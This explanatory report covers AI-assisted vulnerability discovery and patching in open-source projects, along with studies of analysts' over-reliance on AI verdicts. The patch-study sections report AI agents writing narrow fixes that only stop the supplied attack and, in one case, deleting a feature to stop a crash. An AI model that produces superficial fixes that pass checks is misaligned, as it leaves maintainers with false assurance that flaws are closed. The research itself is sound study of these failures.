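The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, has paused its payments. HackerOne attributed the pause to AI upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which relied on the program, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. The pause suggests that accurate reports, like false ones, can overwhelm a project.

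### What does a proof of concept settle?

Reviewers could have identified most of the invented crashes of 2025 by running a proof of concept and checking that it used the real program. The two reports from September 2025 also included demonstration code.

Demonstrations have also become easy to produce. Stenberg says that building one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Requiring a proof of concept will therefore stop fabricated reports, but it will no longer hold back people who run a tool and send in everything it finds.

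A demonstration of a bug shows that the program misbehaves under conditions the demonstration's author chose. Many recent reports to curl depend on strange combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. In others, the fault would occur every time, so any developer whose application triggered it would notice at once. Before calling either kind of bug a vulnerability, a maintainer has to judge whether an attacker could create the same conditions in somebody else's software.

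Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a more serious flaw in curl and reported it to the project on 15 September. It needed the same sort of judgement. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and run its own code on the victim's machine. The report included a packaged test environment for reproducing the problem, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours.

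The team then had to decide how dangerous the flaw was. The victim would need to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker would need to know what kind of system the victim was using, and would have only about 23 bytes for the attack code. Memory would also have to be arranged in a pattern that differs from one system to the next. Most attempts would just crash the program. The team rated the flaw high instead of critical, but still released the next version two weeks early. That version also dealt with 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

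A proof of concept also can't show whether someone has already reported the flaw. The lack of a proof of concept doesn't prove that the code is safe, since some flaws appear only with particular hardware or timing.

### Patch the Planet

Some programmes have people check AI findings before maintainers see them. One is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched in June 2026. Trail of Bits engineers search a project's code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, and write fixes as well as reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. OpenAI says this was necessary because its models produce "a high volume of false positives".

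The engineers first reproduce the evidence, which catches made-up claims and misreadings of the code. They then compare the finding with the project's documentation and its *threat model*, which states which attacks the software is meant to withstand and which precautions are left to its users. For example, a library might require applications to check a file's size before calling it. If an application skips the check and the library crashes, the crash is real, but the application may be at fault.

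Models often get the threat model wrong, because it may not follow from the code. One maintainer who took part said that other AI-written reports were usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that security documentation written by the developers of a Python cryptography library sharply reduced false positives.

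Reviewers also correct the severity rating. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate everything as critical unless they are given guidance. A project that receives many exaggerated ratings can't use them to decide which reports to read first. OSS Scanner, however, rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low.

Finding duplicate reports is the easiest task to automate. Even a simple AI tool does it well if it compares the lines of code cited as the flaw in each report. One Trail of Bits pipeline searches for flaws that resemble old CVEs, then has agents reject likely false positives and duplicates before an engineer sees the rest. This saves the engineer a lot of reading, but the agents may reject real vulnerabilities.

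In its first week the programme covered 19 projects. The engineers publicly filed 51 issues and proposed 64 sets of changes to the code, 37 of which maintainers had accepted when Trail of Bits published its account. By early November the programme had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written fixes for 679 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the fixes. (Whether such fixes are good enough to release is a separate question.)

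These figures exclude the candidates the engineers rejected, so they don't show how often the models were right. The maintainers' comments are enthusiastic, but the programme chose which ones to publish. One project found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although many people had already run AI tools on its code. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, considered a group of private reports so serious that they wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

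curl's own count is more modest. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on its code and produced a list of 22 issues. The maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. One in 22 sounds poor, but the list covered problems of varying severity and the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities. The few false positives are more telling, because they had apparently survived an expert's review.

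### Anthropic's scanning of open-source software

Anthropic reports that it used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 candidates (possible vulnerabilities that nobody has reviewed yet) by 22 May 2026. It passes some of these to six outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and write a report for the maintainer.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical and that reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. Outside firms did nearly all of the reviews, and Anthropic did the rest. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. They gave the other 493 real findings, almost a third of those confirmed, a lower rating. Exact agreement on severity may have been rarer, since a finding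 moved from critical to high would still count towards the 1,094. The figures also don't show how often the model rated a dangerous flaw too low, because they cover only findings it had rated high or critical.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and predicted nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This estimate is fair if the reviewed findings were typical of the rest, but too high if the firms reviewed the most convincing ones first.

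Counts for all severity levels exist for two dates. The May counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), and the November counts come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which also includes findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
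| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates by November, so the 94.2% figure is weak evidence about the other 31,590. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these may include false positives.

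Anthropic also uses "confirmed" more broadly than curl does. It counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the project's threat model. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes misjudge a finding, and considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure.

Duplicates have also affected the totals. Three of the November figures, including the number of reports, were lower than in October, partly because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated each other, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, checked the findings whose details Anthropic had published and found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such findings may be correct, but they no longer help the project.

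The small number of fixes made some observers suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. He had a point when he wrote this in June, because maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported findings. By November they had fixed about 12%.

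Anthropic gave several reasons in May for the missing fixes. Most reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason explains less by November, when the oldest reports were more than five months old. But a missing fix is still weak evidence that a finding was false, because a maintainer may accept a report and not have time to act on it.

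Anthropic has made its claims partly checkable. It publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from a finding's full details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether Anthropic has changed them. A matching hash doesn't show that the finding was correct. The list also has only 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates.

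### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The share of findings confirmed depends on what the checker counts and on whether anyone filters the findings first, so the same tool can produce both the 94% reported for Anthropic's models and the 15% for reports sent to curl. Suppose a tool makes 100 findings, of which 10 are vulnerabilities, 75 are ordinary bugs and 15 are mistakes. A project that receives them all and counts only vulnerabilities would confirm 10%. An outside firm that counts every real bug would confirm 85%. If engineers first discard the 15 mistakes and 70 of the ordinary bugs, the project would receive 15 reports and confirm 10 of them, or 67%.

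The table shows how much these conditions vary in the real cases.

| Findings | Who produced them | Who checked them | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl's inbox, spring 2026 | Outsiders, nearly all using AI | curl's maintainers | No total published | 15–16% vulnerabilities |
| OpenSSL's inbox, 12 months | Outsiders, with or without AI | OpenSSL's developers | A little over 400 | 43 published vulnerabilities, about one in ten |
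| One week's work on curl, June 2026 | Trail of Bits with OpenAI | Trail of Bits, then curl's maintainers | 22 | 1 vulnerability (5%) |
| OSS Scanner's findings in curl, November 2026 | Anthropic | curl's maintainers | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities (11%), 41 real problems (91%) |
| Open-source scanning, to November 2026 | Anthropic | Outside firms | 6,376 | 6,009 real (94%), including duplicates |

OSS Scanner's results suggest that the confirmation rate depends most on what counts as a confirmed finding. Curl's maintainers judged 91% of the findings to be real problems, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms found across many projects, but they judged only 11% to be vulnerabilities. The curl results come from one heavily tested project, and nearly all of the findings were minor, whereas Anthropic prioritizes serious findings when it reports reviewed ones to maintainers. A less heavily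 tested project might have confirmed a larger share as vulnerabilities.

The reviewers' incentives also differ. Maintainers who accept a vulnerability have to fix it, publish a notice and explain it to users, so they have a reason to be strict. The outside firms work for Anthropic and don't have to maintain the software. Nothing suggests that this biased their verdicts, but a maintainer's agreement is stronger evidence than a firm's that a finding matters to the project.

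### What does it cost to check?

AI has made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper than checking the results. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete fuzzing set-up for a widely used library in under a day, work that Trail of Bits estimates would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells software for protecting applications. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000.

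That is 1,780 hours of work at about $72 an hour. If the engineers checked only the 1,000 findings the scan rated high, they would spend about $36,000, but they would miss any dangerous flaw it had rated too low. The company benefits if ordinary scanning looks expensive, but its estimate of 30 minutes per finding may still be too low, because Stenberg says curl needs hours to days to assess each report.

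Better reports can actually take longer to check. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist fairly quickly, but has to follow a plausible one through the code. The cost of each confirmed vulnerability is:

review hours per confirmed vulnerability = average hours per report / share confirmed

A rising confirmation rate doesn't mean that the maintainers' job is getting easier. If poor reports take half an hour each to check and 5% of them are vulnerabilities, the project spends 10 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. If good reports take four hours each and 15% are vulnerabilities, it spends about 27 hours. These times are illustrative, and some of the extra work also turns up ordinary bugs worth fixing.

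Long reports add to the maintainers' work. Stenberg says every AI-written report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself, and that people still write better summaries. Maintainers can usually fix a problem quickly once they have confirmed it, but eleven of the reported bugs were still unresolved when he described the 45 findings from OSS Scanner.

By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become worried about his hours. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for all of July and used the time to rest, review new features and improve the documentation. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says that there were no emergencies and that the break had almost no drawbacks for the people involved, though he couldn't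 yet rule out that attackers had gained from it.

The backlog the maintainers had feared didn't appear at first. Stenberg (2026) received seven reports in the first week of August and confirmed one, a low-severity vulnerability. By October, however, he described the maintainers as close to the limit of what they could manage.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg admits the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. He doesn't expect the change to reduce the work on each report, but hopes to spread that work among more people.

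He has also said that curl may reconsider its place in OSS Scanner if the findings stay as trivial as the 45 it received in November. But the same tool found September's flaw, one of the worst in curl for a long time. A project that stops reading such reports saves many hours but may miss the next serious flaw.

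## Can AI-written security fixes be released without review?

Studies from 2026 suggest that releasing every AI-written patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes a project's tests would be unsafe for complex vulnerabilities. The best agents' patches nearly always stop the attack in the bug report, but many leave the flaw open to a different attack or break something else. A project with a long backlog may want to skip review because an AI model can write a patch for two or three dollars.

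### What a fix has to do

A correct fix meets four conditions:

1. It stops the demonstrated attack.
2. It removes the underlying flaw, so that other attacks on it fail too.
3. It preserves the program's intended behaviour.
4. It adds no new flaw.

Anyone who has the proof of concept can check the first condition by running it again. The other three are harder to check. Suppose a website lets visitors read files from a folder called `public`. An attacker asks for `../passwords.txt`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program returns a file from outside `public`. An agent might add a check at the top of the function:

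```python
def read_file(name):
    if name.startswith("../"):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    return open("public/" + name).read()
```

This blocks the proof of concept. But if `public` contains a folder called `images`, the attacker can ask for `images/../../passwords.txt`, which goes down one folder and then up two. That name doesn't start with `../`, so the program returns the password file anyway. A better fix works out where the file really is before opening it:

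```python
from pathlib import Path
PUBLIC = Path("public").resolve()

def read_file(name):
    path = (PUBLIC / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(PUBLIC):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    return path.read_text()
```

A patch that rejected every name containing a slash would also stop both attacks, but visitors could no longer open `images/logo.svg`, so it would fail the third condition. A patch that copied the rejected name into an error page might fail the fourth, because an attacker could hide a malicious script in the name.

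Even the better fix would break any link that the site's owner had deliberately placed in `public` to a folder elsewhere. Testing would reveal this only if someone had thought to write a test for such links.

### The 1Password study

The most widely reported figures come from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, an August 2026 paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. They chose only recent vulnerabilities, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training, and only complex ones, whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or code paths.

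Each model made 20 attempts at every vulnerability in each of 27 set-ups. These combined nine prompts with three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration of the code. That produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

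- 26.0% resolved the vulnerability without materially changing the program's behaviour or adding a flaw.
- 20.1% resolved it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it unresolved, added a new vulnerability, or did both.

Most patches in the last group still left attackers a way in. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 2.3% fixed the original vulnerability but added a new one.

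More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, because they blocked access to the dangerous code without removing it. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that ran it as code. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often neutralised certain characters in the input instead. An attacker who got past this character filter could still reach the dangerous component.

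### Trail of Bits' reply

Naik, writing for Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, replied in September that 1Password's benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Wheeler summarises Naik's objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF): some of 1Password's prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. By Naik's count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

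The two figures are compatible because 86% is the share of patches that met the first condition, while 26.0% is the share that 1Password's graders thought met all four. Naik also counted only about half as many patches. According to Wheeler, the reply itself says that 86% greatly overstates the rate of successful repair.

The objection to the prompts matters more, because a model that follows a wrong instruction might write a good fix without it. 1Password now reports that 31% of patches were clean fixes when the models received only correct guidance, compared with 15% when they received wrong guidance. If those figures are right, the misleading prompts lowered the overall share of clean fixes by only about five percentage points.

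However, Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes the original paper's figures as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The two accounts agree on the figure for wrong guidance, so 1Password may have changed which prompts it counts as correct. According to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, 24.7% of patches were clean fixes when the prompt gave no guidance on the fix. This suggests that the models struggled even without wrong guidance, though correct guidance may help a lot.

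Real prompts may also contain mistakes, since bug reports can recommend the wrong change, as one of OSS Scanner's did for curl. HeadTopics reports that the models sometimes followed a wrong instruction even after their own tools had found evidence against it.

Trail of Bits' other two objections are harder to assess. 1Password accepts that its settings and limits may have held the agents back, but defends the limits as plausible for a working developer. It says the next step is to find out whether stronger testing changes the results. 1Password revised the paper on 26 October but kept the 26.0% figure. Hoodlet was not an author of the changes.

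### Problems with the grading

The two models also graded the patches, both their own and each other's. According to Ottenheimer's account of the paper, the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

The answer key was wrong in one case. The Linux maintainers' first fix contained a small error, which they corrected in the next change, but the graders treated the first fix as correct. Of the 783 Linux patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught only 24. If the graders passed all the other 224 as clean fixes, correcting those grades would lower the overall share of clean fixes from 26% to about 22%.

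Trail of Bits' objections suggest that better-equipped agents would write more good fixes, while the known grading errors suggest that 1Password counted too many bad ones as good. The study can't support a figure as precise as 26.0%, and it provides little evidence about simple vulnerabilities. Wheeler notes that news summaries often left out the restriction to complex ones. Tarre (2026) mentions it in the article *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, but not in the headline. Bressers (2026) also left it out of the title of an October podcast episode with Hoodlet, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

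Both sides have a stake in the dispute. 1Password was launching a research unit, and Trail of Bits was partly defending its own work, because 1Password's paper uses two patches from Patch the Planet to illustrate the limits of AI fixes. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all three 1Password authors had come from Trail of Bits, where she had also worked. She criticises the paper for ignoring earlier research and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". But 1Password has published every patch, so other researchers can grade them again.

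### Does the gap appear in other tests?

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, avoids several of these problems. It gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities to fix in C and C++ programs. The agents received the crash report, a proof of concept and the tools to build and run the program. They were given no wrong guidance and were free to test.

On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the official fix, which the models had probably seen in training. To limit memorisation in PatchBench, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They also wrote their own reference fixes, because some official ones left the cause of the vulnerability in place or included unrelated changes.

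They then tested each patch with many variations of the original attack and many harmless inputs. The patched program had to produce the same output as the reference fix on the harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. About 207 of its patches stopped the attack, and 81 of those were faulty. In 41 of the 81, the agent had added a narrow check near the crash and left other routes open.

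One of the study's real examples resembles the file-reading patch above. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, one part of the program crashed because another part had prepared the data wrongly. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. The same mistake still caused a crash through a different function, and some inputs that no longer crashed produced wrong answers. In another case, an agent stopped a crash by deleting the feature that contained it.

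PatchBench excludes vulnerabilities that an agent could locate by following the crash report, so it is harder than everyday work. All the models also ran at medium reasoning effort, so the results don't fully answer Trail of Bits' objection. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Better models made more difference. With the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%.

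### The AI Cyber Challenge

The gap was already present in 2025, when the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that found and fixed vulnerabilities automatically. Experts had written 63 flaws for the contest, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs, so the models couldn't have memorised the fixes.

Researchers later gave the same 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an older model. They checked automatically whether each patch compiled, passed the tests and stopped the crash, then reviewed the patches by hand. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the agent fixed 33 of the 63 correctly. That was about 62% of the patches that passed the automatic checks, which implies that roughly 53 passed. Shen and colleagues report that across the systems reviewed, including Team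 Atlanta's own, between 16% and 38% of the patches that passed were wrong.

| Test | Passed the basic check | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password's six complex vulnerabilities | 86% stopped the supplied attack (Trail of Bits' count) | 26.0% (1Password's count) |
| PatchBench, best of 11 agents | 97.2% stopped the supplied attack | 59.2% |
| AI Cyber Challenge flaws, Claude Code with an older model | About 84% passed all automatic checks | 52% |

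The rows differ too much in difficulty and grading to rank the agents. But in each test, a large share of the patches that passed the basic check turned out to be wrong.

PatchBench also tested three of the leading systems from the 2025 final, including Buttercup from Trail of Bits. They solved between 29.6% and 48.4% of the tasks, fewer than general-purpose agents using the same models. Shen and colleagues think this is partly because the competition systems follow fixed procedures that made up for the weak planning of earlier models but create unnecessary work for newer ones.

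### Which patches do maintainers accept?

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of Patch the Planet's fixes by early November. The other 30% includes patches they hadn't yet considered and any they had rejected. The acceptance rate doesn't show what would happen without review, because experts at Trail of Bits direct the work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, but it didn't include the number of rejected fixes with that figure.

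Maintainers make mistakes too, so their acceptance of a fix doesn't prove that it's correct. Developers of the freenginx web server replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which Ottenheimer reports let a visitor crash the server. The Linux maintainers' first fix also had to be corrected. Ottenheimer points out that 1Password never measured how often people would have fixed the same six vulnerabilities correctly, so its study can't show that AI is worse than people at fixing them.

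That weakens any claim that people should write the fixes, but it hardly justifies skipping review. Anthropic, which made one of the two models in the study, told 1Password that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. This advice carries some weight because it goes against Anthropic's interest in having customers trust its models to work alone.

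### Is checking a patch as hard as writing one?

1Password argues that AI may save no effort on complex vulnerabilities. According to its paper, as quoted by Wheeler, a reviewer often needs to understand at least as much to judge a patch as a programmer would to write a correct one. The reviewer would then spend most of the time rejecting bad patches.

This is an argument from experience, and 1Password says its cost figures don't include the work of confirming that a fix is complete. A simple calculation shows when it would hold:

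review time per good fix = review time per patch / share of patches that are good

If 26% of patches are good, a reviewer reads about four for each one worth keeping, so AI saves time only if each review takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to write the fix. If 59% are good, as in PatchBench, AI saves time as long as each review takes less than 59% of that time.

But the calculation assumes that the reviewer starts afresh with every patch, although most of her understanding carries over from one to the next. Suppose a developer needs six hours to understand a flaw and four more to write the fix. If she instead reviews four AI patches, three of them bad, she still needs six hours to understand the flaw, plus an hour for each patch, so she spends ten hours either way. If tests discard two of the bad patches first, she spends eight. So 1Password is probably right that understanding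 the flaw is most of the work, but a project that tests its patches well could still save some time.

AI should save more time on simple flaws. OpenSSF's guide says that many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing only one line or a few adjacent lines, and that AI can be especially good at these fixes once someone has told it what to fix. For example, if a program releases the same memory twice, deleting the second release may be enough. A reviewer can read the change in a minute, and tests can confirm that the crash is gone and that normal inputs still work.

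Tests help much less when the flaw lies in the program's design or can be reached by several routes. They also help less when a correct fix should change what the program does, because someone has to decide on the new behaviour. With the Spring AI vulnerability, for example, a patch that left the dangerous component in place would pass a test that tried only the original malicious input.

Better tests can reduce the reviewer's work even for hard fixes. In PatchBench, comparing the patched program's output with that of the reference fix caught many faulty patches that had passed every other check. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

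A project that is still working on a fix has no reference fix to compare against. It can run thousands of ordinary inputs through the old and patched programs and have a person review only the differences. This would catch changes such as the deleted feature, but it can't distinguish intended changes from mistakes. Even with a reference fix, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the underlying flaw in place.

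## Do security analysts follow wrong advice from AI?

Human review protects against an AI tool's mistakes only if the reviewer notices them. In the best experiment on working analysts so far, some phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away access) carried a wrong AI verdict of "not malicious". Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Analysts still made fewer mistakes overall with the tool than without it. Very little other evidence comes from professionals.

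### How to measure automation bias

Suppose an analyst sees an AI tool's verdict on each of 100 alerts and judges whether each alert is an attack or harmless. The tool is right in 80 cases, and she follows it in 76 of them. It is wrong in the other 20, and she follows it in 15. She gets 76 + 5 = 81 right, one more than the tool would alone, because she corrects five of its errors and adds four of her own.

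She agrees with the tool 91 times, but even a perfect analyst would agree with it 80 times, so her agreement alone doesn't show blind acceptance. High agreement is just as hard to interpret in a real workplace. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in one SOC reused an AI companion's output in more than 90% of cases when they wrote the closing report on a ticket. They may have trusted it too much, or it may usually have been right.

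To find out whether the tool misled the analyst, a researcher has to know how she would have judged the same alerts without it, and has to look separately at the cases where the tool was right and where it was wrong. Suppose that alone she would have got 74 right:

| | Tool right (80 cases) | Tool wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 60 correct | 14 correct | 74 |
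| Analyst with the tool | 76 correct | 5 correct | 81 |

The effect of the advice then has two parts:

benefit of right advice = 76/80 − 60/80 = 20 percentage points

harm of wrong advice = 14/20 − 5/20 = 45 percentage points

The tool corrects 16 answers the analyst would have got wrong and misleads her on nine she would have got right. She is clearly biased towards it, but she still gets seven more answers right with it than without it. If her habits stayed the same, she would stop benefiting once the tool's accuracy fell below about 69%, the point where gains and losses balance (0.69 × 20 ≈ 0.31 × 45).

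Now suppose she would have judged only five of the 20 alerts correctly without the tool, because those alerts are hard for anyone. She would still agree with the tool 91 times and accept 15 wrong verdicts, but the tool would not have made her less accurate on those 20 alerts.

Researchers can compare verdicts made with and without AI by giving the same cases to two groups, or by having the same people judge each case twice. They usually have to plant wrong advice, because a good tool makes too few mistakes to study. If they plant too much, participants will learn to distrust the tool, so most experiments give each person wrong advice in only a handful of cases.

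### Working analysts and planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft tool that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, 123 of whom had at least a year's experience. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

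He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group, of 52 analysts, had no AI. Another, of 56, saw the tool's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails sorted by the tool, with those it had classified as malicious first, but didn't know a tool was involved.

The tool had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. He included one phishing email with a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict in each analyst's queue. He attached explanations that fitted the emails' content. For example, an email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

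| Tool's verdict | Analysts correct with the verdict | Analysts correct without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| "Not malicious", right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% | 0.568 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% | 0.001 |

The "not malicious" verdicts led analysts to raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. If 50 of 1,000 emails with that verdict were actually phishing, then by these percentages, analysts who saw the verdict would raise about 200 fewer false alarms and miss about 15 more attacks than analysts without AI.

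Each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, so the results are imprecise. The 29-point rise in missed attacks could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 46 points. For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the plausible change ranges from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 25. Bono concludes that analysts don't "rubber-stamp" malicious verdicts, and they did spend more time on malicious emails with the tool. But an experiment of this size could easily have missed a fairly large effect.

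The order of the emails may also explain some of the rise in missed attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts found the mislabelled phishing email in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise harmless, whereas those without AI saw their emails in random order. After a dozen harmless emails, people may expect the next one to be harmless too. Results from the group that saw the sorted emails without the verdicts could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono reports these percentages only for the other two groups.

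Bono argues from this result that analysts should not read emails the tool labels harmless, because they mostly agree with the tool anyway and their time is better spent elsewhere. Microsoft's product already works this way. But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the tool was made to miss, and nobody would catch any of them if the tool closed those emails unread. With a tool that misses one attack in five, as in the experiment, analysts who read only the flagged emails would catch about 70% of attacks. If they read every email and saw the tool's verdicts, they would catch about 81%, but in this experiment they would have had to read 25 emails instead of five.

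Microsoft has an interest in showing that its product works, but the most relevant figure here is also the least favourable to the product in the paper. Bono's trial appears to be the only published experiment that gave working security analysts deliberately wrong AI verdicts and compared them with analysts who had no AI. The direct evidence that wrong AI advice causes professionals to miss attacks therefore comes from 56 people who each judged one email with a wrong verdict.

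### Experiments on people who aren't analysts

Other security experiments have used students, researchers or office workers. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran two tasks with 58 participants, a few of whom took part in both. In one, 34 people from various professions each judged six emails, three alone and three with help from Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with help from GPT-4. None of the 24 was a professional analyst or had practical experience of detecting intrusions.

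Performance improved in both tasks. In the traffic task, participants caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with GPT-4, which caught 50% by itself. People and models did better together than either did alone, unlike in the average experiment Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. But every participant did the traffic task alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Tariq and colleagues also counted how often the advice changed people's minds:

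| | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then accepted correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Right at first, then accepted wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong at first, and ignored correct advice | 8 | 6 |

Advice helped 28 times and did harm eight times. One non-expert participant said the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)". Another thought a traffic sample was an intrusion and kept that view after noticing that GPT-4 had called the sample normal while listing suspicious features.

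The models gave too little wrong advice for the eight harmful changes to show how likely people are to follow it. Only 9% of the models' answers about emails were wrong, or about 12 answers, and several of those may have been about the same email. The researchers had also told the models not to agree too readily with the user, so an ordinary chatbot might have done more harm. People followed the advice more often when the model sounded certain, even if the advice was wrong.

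Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found mixed effects of using language models on security tasks, though their study is sometimes taken to show that the models make people worse at hard security questions. They gave six tasks to two groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity, 11 without AI and 10 who could use any language model they liked. The students with AI did better on the easy tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised that a harmless email wasn't phishing, compared with 18% of those without it.

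On the hard tasks, both groups did well on two of the four multiple-choice questions, and the students with AI also got a third right. Their answers were inconsistent only on the fourth, where the correct answer was to share threat information with other organisations. Several chose automated response or decoys instead. In a matching exercise, the students with AI also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks where it offers little protection.

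These mistakes look like over-reliance, since several students made similar ones. But Pekaric and colleagues didn't plant the wrong advice, and with about ten people in each group, two or three weak students could have produced the same pattern. They describe the work as exploratory and don't claim it applies to security staff in general.

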